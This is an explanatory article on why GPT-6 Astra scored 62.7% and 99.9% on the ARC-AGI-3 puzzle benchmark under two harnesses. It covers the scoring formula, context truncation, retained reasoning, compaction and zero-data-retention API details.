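# How the software around GPT-6 Astra raised its ARC-AGI-3 score from 62.7% to 99.9%

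## The benchmark, its scoring rule and the two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games for AI systems. The player receives no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal of each game by playing it. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of machine intelligence, launched the benchmark in March 2026, when the best models scored below 1%. On 3 September 2026, the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

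The foundation ran both tests itself, on the same 55 withheld games, but changed the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the setup behind the 62.7% the Standard harness and the one behind the 99.9% the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote in its visible replies. In the Provider Adapter harness, features of OpenAI's own service also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the record of the game when it grew long. The tests also differed in reasoning effort, which governs how much a model reasons before it replies. It was set to "max" for the 62.7% and to "high", two steps lower, for the 99.9%. The Provider Adapter score at max was 98.6%, so this difference hardly matters to the comparison.

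ARC Prize ran the Provider Adapter, though press accounts often call it "OpenAI's harness". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, for example, credits the lower score to ARC Prize's own harness and the higher one to OpenAI's. The label is partly right because the adapter depends on features of OpenAI's API, the interface through which outside software uses the company's models. But any developer can call the same features, as TNW also points out.

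### Models, requests and harnesses

A language model such as GPT-6 Astra is a program that takes in text and produces text. Other software sends it a *request* containing the text to work from and gets back a reply. Playing a game does not change the model, so the model itself retains nothing between requests. For it to take earlier material into account, such as its past moves and their results, either the software must send that material again with each request or the provider must store it and add it back.

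The *context window* is the text a model can take into account in a single request. Its size is limited, and a long game can exceed the limit, in which case some of the text has to be removed. One picture from an ARC-AGI-3 game has 4,096 cells, so a hundred pictures written out as text come to more than 400,000 characters.

Before it replies, a current model usually writes out reasoning, called *hidden reasoning*, in which it compares explanations and plans its next steps. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI trains its models to write this text as private messages, and the company does not show it to users in full. Suppose a model works out over two pages of hidden reasoning that red squares push blue ones, and then replies only "move left". If the next request leaves out those two pages, the model has to work out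 the rule again.

A *harness* is the software that connects the model to its task. It sends the model each new observation, passes the chosen action to the game, and controls how much of its own past the model sees and which tools it has. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) write a working agent as a pair, S = (M, H), where M is the model and H the harness, and they treat a test as measuring the whole pair. ARC Prize published scores for two pairs with the same M and different H.

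### The games

An ARC-AGI-3 game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The player takes one action, the game returns the new grid (or a short series of grids, if something moves), and nothing happens until the next action. ARC Prize defines seven actions besides a reset. Four are usually directions, one varies from game to game and might rotate or pick up an object, one is a click on a cell, and one is an undo. Each game lists which of these are available, but the player has to find out what they do and, if clicking is available, which cells respond to it.

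The instructions to the model open with "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and the rest covers the form of the reply. According to OpenAI, models have no information about how ARC Prize will score them, and during play they see only the grid and the current level number, not a score.

Lehmann and Vahdati describe ft09, one of the public games. Small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. Clicking a tile changes its colour, and in later levels some controls change several tiles together. A person has to click some tiles to find the pattern, though a few clicks may be enough.

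According to the benchmark paper, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games draw on what psychologists call core knowledge: objects persist and collide, shapes have symmetries and insides, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols. The designers also ran automated players that chose moves at random, and required that these players not complete the levels after the first.

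Every game has at least six levels, and the public games have between six and ten. The first level is a deliberately easy tutorial. Later levels are meant to be harder because players must combine what they learned in earlier levels. *Continual-ARC* (2026) found that later levels also introduce new kinds of object in 22 of the 25 public games, and that several games change the parameters of a rule as they progress.

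This makes for a difficult memory task, because only some of what the player has learned still holds on the next level. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) gives an example from the game wa30. The agent cleared the first level on the theory that it was pushing boxes, then failed the second by acting on the same theory. Winning the first level had not shown that the theory was right. Within a level, though, every attempt starts from exactly the same state, according to the game description in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), so an observation from a lost attempt still holds in the next one.

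ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games in three sets. The Public set has 25 games, which anyone can play and study. The Semi-Private set has 55 withheld games, which ARC Prize uses for its official model scores, including both of Astra's. Testing sends these games to the servers of companies such as OpenAI, so some could leak, and ARC Prize requires the companies to agree not to retain any data. The fully private set has the remaining 55 games, which ARC Prize uses for its prize competition.

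ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which games are harder. In the April paper, it described the public games as intentionally easier than the withheld ones. In its current testing rules, the *Official Testing Policy*, it describes the public games as harder and expects higher scores on the Semi-Private set. The results of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, fit the April description. With the Standard harness, it scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the Semi-Private ones. One low-scoring model doesn't settle which set is harder, but the difference is reason enough not to treat a score on one set as a score on the other.

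### The human baseline

ARC Prize scores an AI against people who had never seen the game before. It tested members of the general public in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They received $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Each person got one attempt at a game, was reminded after 20 minutes to finish, and was stopped at 30. They could restart the level they were on but could not return to one they had completed. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* adds that participants got the same opening prompt and list of available actions as the AI.

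Each level has a baseline number of actions. To set it, ARC Prize ranks everyone who completed the level from fewest actions to most and uses the middle player's count, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of players is even. With four or five players, that is the third-place count. Until 14 April 2026, ARC Prize used the second-best player's count. It changed the rule after noticing that on at least one level, an early choice, made before players could know better, locked some of them out of the shortest solution. The second-best count was so tight a baseline that this kind of luck mattered too much.

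Only people who completed a level count towards its baseline, and very few people may complete a hard level. All ten testers finished the public game r11l, but only two of twelve finished sp80, so the slower of those two would set the baseline for its last level. A score of 100% is therefore well above what a typical tester achieved. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average tester, including those who got stuck, scored 48% on the public games.

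### The scoring rule

ARC-AGI-3 is scored by Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"), which depends on which levels the agent completed and how many actions it used. Reasoning and tool calls do not count as actions, so a model can reason at any length before a move without lowering its score, though the extra computation costs money.

For one level, let h be the human baseline and a the number of actions the agent took. Then:

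level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A level the agent does not complete scores 0. For a completed level, the rule squares the ratio of the baseline's actions to the agent's, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. ARC Prize chose squaring to separate agents that play about as efficiently as humans from those that finish but take many more actions.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper is inconsistent about the cap of 1.15. Its formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.15², or about 1.32, but its text gives the maximum as 115%. The formula above follows the current documentation, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, which squares first and then caps the result at 1.15. The foundation's announcement of the April changes also says the level score cap rose from 100% to 115%. An agent reaches the cap with about 7% fewer actions than the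 baseline, and using even fewer does not raise its score further.

The score for a game is an average of its level scores in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. There is also a ceiling that depends on how far the agent got. For a game with n levels, of which the agent completed the first k, the game score is the smaller of these two numbers:

(1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

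(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

Here S₁ is the score for level 1, S₂ for level 2, and so on. The total is the plain average over all games. The ceiling stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on easy ones. If it completes four of a game's five levels, it cannot score more than 10/15, or 66.7%, on that game.

An agent must finish every level to score 100% on a game, but it can make up for slowness on one level with speed on another. Suppose a game has five levels and the agent matches the human count on levels 2 to 4. Taking twice as many actions as the human count on level 1 loses 0.75 of a weighted point, and reaching the cap on level 5 gains 5 × 0.15, which is also 0.75, so the game score is exactly 100%.

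If the withheld games are about as long as the public ones, a score of 99.9% means that Astra finished every level of every game. In a ten-level game the last level carries 10/55 of the weight, so missing that level in a single game would lower an average over 55 games by a third of a percentage point, to at most 99.7%. The 62.7% is not the share of games won, and it doesn't show how many games Astra finished, because the same score could come from many unfinished games or from slow play in finished ones. By 17 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2, at 100.00%.

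To save money, ARC Prize also stops an agent once it has used five times the human action count on a level. A level finished right at the limit earns 1/25, or 4%, and a slower finish would earn even less, so the foundation considers the effect on scores negligible. This is true for the level itself, but the levels come in sequence. An agent that runs out of actions on level 3 also loses its chance at levels 4 and 5, which carry more weight and which it might have played well.

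### A worked example

Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 20 actions. An agent matches the baseline on level 1, takes 1.25, 2 and 4 times as many actions as the baseline on levels 2, 3 and 4, and hits the cut-off on level 5.

| Level | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
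| 4 | 80 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 100, not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 15 | 3.28 |

The game score is 3.28/15, or about 22%, although the agent completed four of the five levels. At human pace on those four levels, it would have scored 66.7%, so the extra actions lowered the score by about 45 percentage points. Not completing the fifth level lowered it by another 33.

An agent that loses what it has learned between levels can easily produce a pattern like this. The human testers played each game straight through in one sitting, so the baseline for level 4 includes the moves they needed to discover what was new there, but none for relearning earlier lessons such as what the controls do. If 20 actions are enough for someone who remembers levels 1 to 3, an agent that spends 5 more on rediscovering old rules scores 0.64, one that spends 20 more scores 0.25, and one that needs more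 than 80 extra is removed from the game. These losses are concentrated in the later levels, which depend most on earlier knowledge and carry the highest weights.

An agent that keeps everything still needs its earlier conclusions in a form it can check and revise. In the runs that Wu and colleagues studied, the most damaging error was a fixed value that had been right on one level but was wrong on the next.

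Losing memory doesn't always lower the score either. If the past moves and grids are still in the request, a model can work out the rules from them again by reasoning alone, which takes time and money but no actions. The score drops when that record is also gone, or when the new analysis is wrong and the agent has to go back to testing things in the game.

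## The Standard harness and its visible notes

The Standard harness erases a model's record of a game in two stages. After every move, it discards the model's hidden reasoning. Once the game has run for a few dozen moves, it also starts discarding the oldest grids, actions and replies. To keep information for longer, the model has to write it in a visible reply and write it again before the harness discards that reply.

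### One turn of the game

After the model acts, for example by clicking on a square, the game returns one or more new grids. ARC Prize's setup passes on at most seven grids per action, according to *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a different harness for the same games.

The harness writes each grid as text, with a number for each cell's colour, and adds it to the end of the conversation, after the earlier grids and the model's earlier replies. It then sends the model the *system prompt*, a set of instructions that stays the same in every request, followed by the whole conversation.

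The model reasons in private, then writes a reply. The reply must name an action but can include any other text. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the documentation for the testing software, the model can name the action in ordinary text or in a short structured format. For a click, the structured format also needs two coordinates, each from 0 to 63. If a structured reply is invalid, the harness tries again. Under the April system prompt, which the *ARC-AGI-3* paper prints in full, only the final action in a reply counts, so the model can discuss several moves before settling on one.

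The harness sends that action to the game and the next turn begins. The harness keeps the visible text of the reply in the conversation but drops the hidden reasoning. The April prompt has one sentence on this: "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." A model can infer from this that it may leave notes for itself. The prompt includes no warning that hidden reasoning doesn't count as part of the reply, or that the reply will also drop out of the conversation after enough turns.

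The model has nowhere else to store anything. ARC Prize leaves tools such as code execution switched off unless a test's configuration declares them, so the model can't save a file or write a program that keeps track of the board.

| Material | In the next request? | When the conversation reaches the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Visible replies, with notes and actions | Yes | Lost, oldest first |
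| Grids from the game | Yes | Lost, oldest first |
| Hidden reasoning | No | Already lost |

OpenAI looked at how GPT-5.6 Sol played under these conditions. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes beside them, but not the plans and insights that had led to them. It spent a long time on each action and made little progress.

### Rolling truncation

The length limit is 175,000 characters. When the conversation exceeds it, the harness removes the oldest messages, a method known as rolling truncation. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the window holds

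175,000 / 4,096 ≈ 42.7

or 42 complete grids. The assumption of one character per cell looks about right. Models read text in short pieces called tokens, and Han and colleagues count roughly 4,000 tokens for a grid written as text. OpenAI reports that its models read these grids at about one token per character.

Forty-two turns is an upper bound, because 42 grids take up 172,032 characters and leave fewer than 3,000 for the system prompt and the model's replies. Longer notes push old grids out sooner. The window holds 38 turns if the model writes 500 characters of notes per turn, but only 28 if it writes 2,000. Animations reduce the number of turns much more. If every action returned seven grids, the window would hold only six turns.

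A single level can be longer than this. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that level 6 of the public game vc33 takes about 50 actions. A model playing it at that pace would no longer see its first moves by the end of the level. ARC Prize knew about the general problem in April. The same paper calls context management a central challenge of the benchmark and warns that a simple rolling window of grids soon uses up a model's context.

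Writing the grids as text makes the problem worse. Han and colleagues estimate that a picture of the same grid takes about 308 tokens, a thirteenth of the text version. When they replaced the text grids in ARC Prize's setup with pictures, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 47.3%. They credit the model's ability to reason from images, but smaller observations may also have left room for a longer history, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. In their own harness, which stores every past grid and lets the model look any of them up, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about as well with text grids as with pictures. This hints that room mattered in ARC Prize's setup, since the model can evidently read text grids when it doesn't have to rely on the context window to remember them.

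Once the window fills, rolling truncation also keeps it nearly full for the rest of the game, and OpenAI notes that models perform slightly worse with a fuller window.

Removing old messages can also cost more money. Providers charge much less for the opening part of a request if it is identical to the opening of an earlier one, because they can reuse their earlier work. Removing the oldest message changes the opening, so most of what follows loses the discount. *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) measured this on artificial tasks with gpt-6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model. The share of input that qualified for the discount was 94% with the full history and 48% with a rolling window. The window used 10 to 16% fewer tokens but cost 2.9 to 4 times as much. The ratio depends on each provider's prices, but ARC Prize's Standard harness also removes its oldest messages, so a long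 game should lose the discount there too.

### The version behind Astra's score

OpenAI described the harness in July, and ARC Prize published Astra's scores on 3 September, so the harness could have changed in between. The testing software is open source, and Lencevicius ran it as it stood on 21 September. That version still sent back only the visible text of earlier replies and still dropped the oldest turns at 175,000 characters. Since the harness had both features before and after Astra's scores came out, it almost certainly had them during the 62.7% run.

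By 21 September, the system prompt had changed to include a direct invitation to take notes: "Include any context you want to carry forward in your reply". Astra may have played the games with this prompt or with the April version. The difference could matter, because a model may write fewer notes when the prompt doesn't invite them.

It was also unclear whether ARC Prize had meant to discard the hidden reasoning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the point in dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older interface without features that Anthropic already offered for its Claude models. That might have explained the July result, but it can't explain Astra's, because by September ARC Prize had a second harness that kept the reasoning and had deliberately retained the first as a minimal interface that is the same for every provider.

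### Astra's shorthand

ARC Prize published several of the notes that Astra chose to carry forward, from frames 219 and 235 of the public game s5i5 and frame 708 of wa30. The window held at most 42 grids, so the oldest grid Astra could have seen was number 178 at frame 219 and number 667 at frame 708. By frame 708, 94% of the game so far was no longer in the window.

The game wa30 has nine levels, according to *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), which tested a coding agent on the public games. Even if Astra was on the last level at frame 708, it had averaged about 79 frames per level, nearly twice what the window holds.

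In s5i5, the player clicks on controls to lengthen, shorten and rotate coloured mechanisms. At frame 219, Astra's notes included this description of the board:

`L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…`

`L8` means level 8. According to ARC Prize, `q2` is a rotation index, a number Astra had assigned to one of the positions the hub can turn to. The bracket probably means that the mechanism of colour 8 then points down. `14=1` gives the length of the colour-14 mechanism as 1. From the same frame comes a plan:

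`extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`

In this three-step sequence, Astra would lengthen the colour-8 mechanism to 3, pull the colour-10 mechanism back to 2, and then shorten the colour-8 mechanism to 1. The order matters, and a grid wouldn't show it. A model that received only the current grid in its next request might see colour 8 at length 3, but it couldn't tell from the grid that it was partway through the sequence.

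At frame 235, Astra recorded where the controls were:

`9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)`

A click at column 39, row 4 shortens the colour-9 mechanism, a click at (49,18) rotates, and a click at (59,11) lengthens colour 14. A player can learn this only by clicking, which uses up actions. Astra's record of three such experiments is 38 characters long, less than a hundredth as long as one grid.

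Astra can combine notes like these. Suppose the colour-14 mechanism has length 1, the plan requires length 3, and each click adds 1. Then Astra needs two clicks at (59,11), and it can work that out without seeing any of the old grids.

The wa30 note describes the player:

`Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`

The player is at column 24, row 20, carrying nothing and facing left. "Turn 5" appears at frame 708, so it can't be a count from the start of the game. Astra was probably counting from the start of a level or numbering the steps of a plan. Astra would have had no reason to write "empty" unless it knew the player could pick things up. The agent that Wu and colleagues studied in wa30 thought it was pushing boxes, so it would have had no reason to record what the player was carrying.

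But a note disappears together with the reply that contains it, so Astra had to keep copying the important ones into new replies. To still see a rule from frame 20 at frame 708, it would have had to copy the rule at least 16 times. The rule was lost if Astra went 42 frames without copying it, and later copies would repeat any copying error.

ARC Prize had seen other models write similar notes, but it found Astra's unusually precise and dense. Older models did much worse at this kind of summary. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* concluded from recordings of play that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had trouble condensing its observations at all. In the game ar25, where pieces move as mirror images of each other, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but never committed to it, and kept comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong. It scored 0.4% on the withheld games with the Standard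 harness. Its replies could also have carried notes, but this helped little because the model couldn't settle on what to put in them.

### What a note leaves out

A note contains only what the model chose to record at the time. Hidden reasoning usually contains much more, including observations with no obvious use yet, explanations the model rejected, and its reasons for favoring one theory over another. Some of this may matter only much later in the game. Han and colleagues similarly point out that when a model first processes an image, it may not be able to predict which details it will need.

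A game in their paper shows how this could happen. Black pieces move together with their reflections across a mirror line, and the player has to cover all the yellow targets. Suppose the line is vertical on level 1. The model notices that when one piece moves right, its twin moves left. In its hidden reasoning, it works out that the two are reflections across the line, but it writes only "twin moves opposite way, left/right". That note is true and is enough to win the level.

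Level 3 introduces a horizontal mirror line that the player can move. Now the twin moves down when the piece moves up, and the two move left and right together. The note is now wrong, though the explanation in the discarded reasoning would still be right. The grids from level 1 have probably left the window by then too, so the model can't reread them and has to rediscover the mirror rule by experimenting.

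Lencevicius measured how often a model writes down something it will need later. In each artificial episode, gpt-6-luna saw a fact, went through a series of routine steps, and then had to pick the fact from ten options. It was right in all 200 episodes when it could see the full history, but in only 15 (7.5%) when a rolling window had dropped the fact, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing. When Lencevicius added the Standard harness's invitation to include context in the reply, the score rose to 28.5%.

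In 21.5% of the episodes, the model's notes still contained the fact when the question came, and the model used it every time. In the rest, it did about as well as guessing, so the failures came from the fact being missing from its notes. Gpt-6-luna is a small model and the episodes were artificial, so the 21.5% should not be taken as an estimate of how often Astra's notes held what it needed.

In another version of the episodes, the model could look up the lost fact. It did so almost exactly once per episode and was right every time, even with the rolling window. The nearest equivalent in ARC-AGI-3 is to repeat the test that first revealed a lost rule, which takes extra actions.

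Notes can also preserve a conclusion without showing how weak the evidence for it was. ARC Prize's analysis of recorded games gives an example from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 playing ka59 in the Standard harness. The model finished level 1 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported the active character. The level was forgiving enough that the mistake didn't matter. Level 2 required matching shapes and pushing things, but the model turned its mistake into a rule that it should click each target to fill it, and the run never recovered.

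Rolling truncation doesn't explain the start of this failure, because a level of 37 actions just about fits in the window. When level 2 began, the window probably still held most of what had happened on level 1. It no longer held Opus's hidden reasoning from that level, including any doubts about the teleporting theory or alternatives to it. Keeping that reasoning might not have prevented the failure, since it would also have included the wrong theory.

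## The Provider Adapter harness, retained reasoning and compaction

The Provider Adapter harness gives the model the same games and actions as the Standard harness, but it uses two features of OpenAI's service to manage the record of the game. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's hidden reasoning available in later requests. *Compaction* replaces a long history with a shorter representation, and the model continues from that.

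A harness can use retained reasoning or compaction without the other. With retained reasoning and rolling truncation, the model would see its recent reasoning but lose the oldest, along with the oldest grids. With compaction but no retained reasoning, it would continue from a condensed record of grids, moves and visible notes, without the reasoning behind those moves and notes.

Retained reasoning also makes the length problem worse. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, a single response can contain anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning. When OpenAI ran the public games with both features in July, it set the length limit at 175,000 tokens. Grids alone would fill that space in about 42 turns. If the model also reasons for 2,000 tokens per move and the harness keeps all of it, the space lasts for

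175,000 / (4,096 + 2,000) ≈ 28.7

or 28 turns. At 10,000 tokens of reasoning per move, it lasts for 12. A harness that keeps hidden reasoning therefore has to shorten the record sooner than one that throws the reasoning away.

### Chaining requests

OpenAI has two interfaces, which differ in how they supply the model with the history of a conversation.

In the older API, Chat Completions, the developer's software stores the conversation and sends all of it as a list of messages with every request. The API returns the model's visible text but not its reasoning, so the software can't include that reasoning in later requests.

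The newer one, the Responses API, returns each response with an identifier and a list of *items*. One item might hold the model's reasoning and another its visible message. To continue the conversation, the software sends the new material with the earlier response's identifier in the `previous_response_id` field. OpenAI's server looks up that response and everything that led to it, puts this history before the new material, and runs the model on the whole.

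In a game, the first request contains the instructions and the first grid. The response, A, contains some reasoning and a move. The second request contains only the second grid and A's identifier, but the model receives the instructions, the first grid, its own reasoning, its move and the second grid, in that order. The third request includes the identifier of the second response, which is linked to A. After 40 moves, the harness has sent 40 grids. With Chat Completions and no length limit, it would have sent the first grid 40 times, the second 39 times and so on, for a total of 820 grids.

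The chain means the harness doesn't have to resend the history, but the model still processes it, and OpenAI bills all the earlier input again with each request. Much of that input should qualify for the discount on input that repeats the opening of an earlier request, because the history changes only at its end until compaction replaces it.

The chain doesn't carry over instructions that the harness puts in the request's separate instructions field. They apply only to that request, so the harness has to send them again with the next one. Instructions in the first message of the conversation stay in the chain. If a developer overlooks this difference, later requests could include the full history of moves but not the instruction to win.

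The software can also manage the history itself. It saves every item from every response, adds the new grid at the end, and sends the whole list back. In this mode the reasoning items arrive encrypted, and the software returns them without decrypting them. The model receives the same history as it would through a chain of identifiers.

### Which reasoning the model gets back

The `reasoning.context` setting in the Responses API controls which of its past reasoning the model gets. With `current_turn`, the model gets only the reasoning from the current turn, even if the history contains older reasoning. With `all_turns`, it also gets the available reasoning from earlier turns.

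A turn starts with a message from the user and lasts until the next one. It includes any *tool calls* the model makes in between, which are requests for outside software to do something and report the result. So under `current_turn`, whether the model keeps its earlier reasoning depends on how the harness presents the game. If every new grid arrives as a user message, each move begins a new turn and the earlier reasoning is lost. If the model moves by calling a tool and gets the new grid as the result, the whole game can be a single turn and the reasoning stays. Under `all_turns`, the model keeps its reasoning in both cases.

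In June 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* said that in an ordinary conversation, the visible text carries over to the next step but the service discards the reasoning. It recommended passing reasoning back only within a series of tool calls. *Using GPT-5.6* then introduced reasoning that persists across turns, with `all_turns` as the default for that family of models. *Using GPT-6* lists persistent reasoning and compaction as features the GPT-6 models support.

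OpenAI recommends `all_turns` when a task's goals and assumptions stay stable, and `current_turn` when the earlier reasoning no longer matters. An ARC-AGI-3 game is only partly stable, and the model's theories may have been wrong from the start. If an agent thought it was pushing an object when it was carrying it, `all_turns` would give it a lot of its own reasoning in favour of pushing, but also the observations behind that theory and any alternatives it had considered. Old reasoning could therefore help or mislead the model, depending on how readily the model revises it.

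OpenAI drops retained reasoning if a conversation moves to another family of models, to a less capable model in the same family, or to another customer's account. From GPT-6.2 on, it also drops a reasoning item if the software has edited anything earlier in the history, though deleting a whole message doesn't trigger this. A harness that shortened old grids in place to save room would lose all the reasoning that came after the first edited grid. The editing rule doesn't affect the Astra runs, but anyone comparing newer models has to account for it. The responses list any removals, so a tester can check for them.

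### Reasoning that ARC Prize can't read

The adapter carries forward what ARC Prize calls "opaque reasoning state (which we don't see)". The model can read this retained reasoning as text, which takes up room in its context window. OpenAI counts the tokens and bills for them but doesn't return the text to the tester.

One reason for the secrecy is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model to imitate another model's outputs. Detailed reasoning from a leading model would be valuable training material for a competitor. OpenAI cites distillation as its reason for removing reasoning items when a conversation changes accounts or moves to a weaker model, and it probably explains the encryption too. Developers can request a summary of the reasoning, but the summary may omit a thought that matters for a later move.

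Retained reasoning makes the adapter's runs harder to study. In the Standard harness, everything the model carries forward is visible text, so anyone reading the recording can reconstruct what Astra had to work with at any frame. ARC Prize's software also saves the model's full responses, but with the adapter these don't contain readable reasoning. If Astra solved level 6 quickly because of something it noticed on level 2 and never wrote down, the recording would show the quick solution, but nobody outside OpenAI could trace it to the earlier observation.

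### Memory under zero data retention

Chaining by identifier works only if the server keeps the earlier responses. OpenAI stores them for 30 days by default. But ARC Prize tests companies' models only under zero data retention agreements. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes this as a commitment to keep neither prompts nor responses after OpenAI has processed a request. Storing the first grid and the model's reasoning about it until the second move would break that commitment.

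For customers with such an agreement, OpenAI treats every request as if storage were turned off, even if the request asks for it. In 2025 this meant that they could not use identifiers at all. OpenAI's *Zero data retention (ZDR) usage* (2025), a help page for its coding agent Codex, reproduces the error they could get, "Previous response cannot be used for this organization".

The encrypted items allow the model to keep its reasoning without OpenAI storing it:

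1. The model reasons about a grid and chooses a move.
2. OpenAI's server encrypts the reasoning, returns it with the move, and keeps no copy.
3. The harness saves the encrypted reasoning with the rest of the game.
4. With the next grid, the harness sends back the whole history, including the encrypted reasoning.
5. The server decrypts the reasoning, runs the model on the complete history, and again keeps nothing.

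The memory is then stored on ARC Prize's computers, in a form that only OpenAI can read. Compaction can work the same way, since the condensed history is also an encrypted item the customer can keep. OpenAI says that compaction on its servers retains no data when storage is off.

Neither ARC Prize's post on Astra nor its testing policy specifies which method the adapter used for the 99.9%. OpenAI used identifiers in July, but it reported results for the public games, which need no protection. For the withheld games, the adapter most likely sent back encrypted items, because that method fits the agreements that ARC Prize requires. It could also have used a WebSocket, a connection that stays open between requests. OpenAI's server can then hold recent responses in temporary memory and still accept their identifiers. The choice affects the games' security but shouldn't affect the score, because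 the model receives the same history.

Even with zero retention, OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate calculations for up to 24 hours on the machines that ran the model, to avoid repeating work on the opening that successive requests share.

### When compaction happens

The developer sets a threshold in tokens, and the server compacts the history when everything it is about to show the model, including retained reasoning, exceeds that threshold. According to OpenAI's compaction guide, this can happen during a response. The server pauses the model, condenses the history, removes the material it no longer needs, and resumes the model. In a game, the model could start thinking about a move with the full history and finish with the condensed one.

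The guide's examples use a threshold of 200,000 tokens, but Astra could work with a much higher one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's specification page, gives a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input, enough for 225 grids if there were no other input. ARC Prize's post doesn't give the threshold for its runs, so we can't tell how often Astra had to continue from a condensed history, though it may never have had to in short games.

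Even Astra's full context window would have been too small for long games. The grids from 708 frames of wa30 come to about 2.9 million tokens, three times what the window holds. With OpenAI's July limit of 175,000 tokens, a game of that length would need at least 16 compactions, and more once the reasoning is included.

Developers can also choose when to request compaction, for example at the end of each level. They must do so while the history still fits in the context window.

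### What compaction produces

Compaction produces an encrypted item that, in OpenAI's words, "carries forward key prior state and reasoning" in fewer tokens. The company describes it as opaque and not meant for people to interpret.

The item probably contains a written summary. OpenAI wrote in July that when a conversation grows too long, "we summarize it and continue", and its compaction guide also refers to the model producing a summary. A sample in MetaCPAN's *OpenAPI::Client::OpenAI::Path::responses compact*, which documents an independently written client for the API, includes an instruction that begins "You are performing a CONTEXT CHECKPOINT COMPACTION". This suggests the server has a model write the summary and then encrypts it. Outsiders can't open the item to check.

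Some of the old conversation may stay outside the encrypted item. The sample result on OpenAI's reference page for on-demand compaction contains the user's original message in plain text, followed by the encrypted item. When OpenAI added support for compaction to its agent-building software, seratch (2025), one of the project's developers, explained that compaction compresses everything except the user's messages.

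That exception could matter for ARC-AGI-3 because grids make up most of a game's text. If the harness sent each grid as a user message and compaction preserved them all, the history would hardly shrink. Automatic compaction doesn't have this problem. OpenAI tells developers who manage their own history that they can drop everything before the latest compaction item, which contains the context needed to continue.

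### What compaction can lose

A summary of 30 or 40 moves has to leave things out, probably including exact copies of old grids, theories the model rejected, and tests that had no visible effect. Some of these may become important later. For example, a control that did nothing on level 2 might open a door on level 5, but a model without a record of that test might not try the control again.

In the mirror-line game, for example, the model worked out on level 1 that the two pieces were reflections. Once compaction replaces that reasoning with a summary, whether the idea still helps when the line turns horizontal depends on the summary's wording. "Pieces are reflected across the line" would still work on the new level, but "The twin moves the opposite way, left and right" would be as misleading as it would be in a visible note.

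The compaction step has better material to work from than a model writing notes in the Standard harness, because it can use the reasoning behind dozens of moves as well as their results. The server also compacts the history without the model having to plan for it.

Errors and omissions can accumulate, because each new summary has to build on the previous one. If every compaction had a 95% chance of preserving a particular detail, independently of the others, the chance of it surviving 16 of them would be

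0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44

or 44%. At 99% per compaction, it would be 85%. These percentages are only illustrative. A rule that the model uses on every level is much more likely to survive than a detail from one early test, because the model keeps mentioning it in new reasoning. Astra's 99.9% also suggests that whatever compaction removed was rarely something the model needed and couldn't recover.

### Other ways to shorten a history

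Compaction is one of several ways to handle a record that has become too long:

| Method | What is left of the old moves | Can a person read it? | Can the model recover an exact old grid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling truncation | Only what the model copied into recent replies | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's compaction | A condensed, encrypted history | No | Only if the condensed version includes it |
| Readable summary | A condensed history in plain text | Yes | Only if the summary includes it |
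| Complete log | Everything | Yes | Yes, by looking it up |

Rolling truncation removes messages by age alone, so in a long game it discards the first test of the controls before it discards a pointless move from the previous turn. Compaction can keep the result of the test and drop the pointless move. It also leaves the context window fairly empty, while truncation leaves it nearly full.

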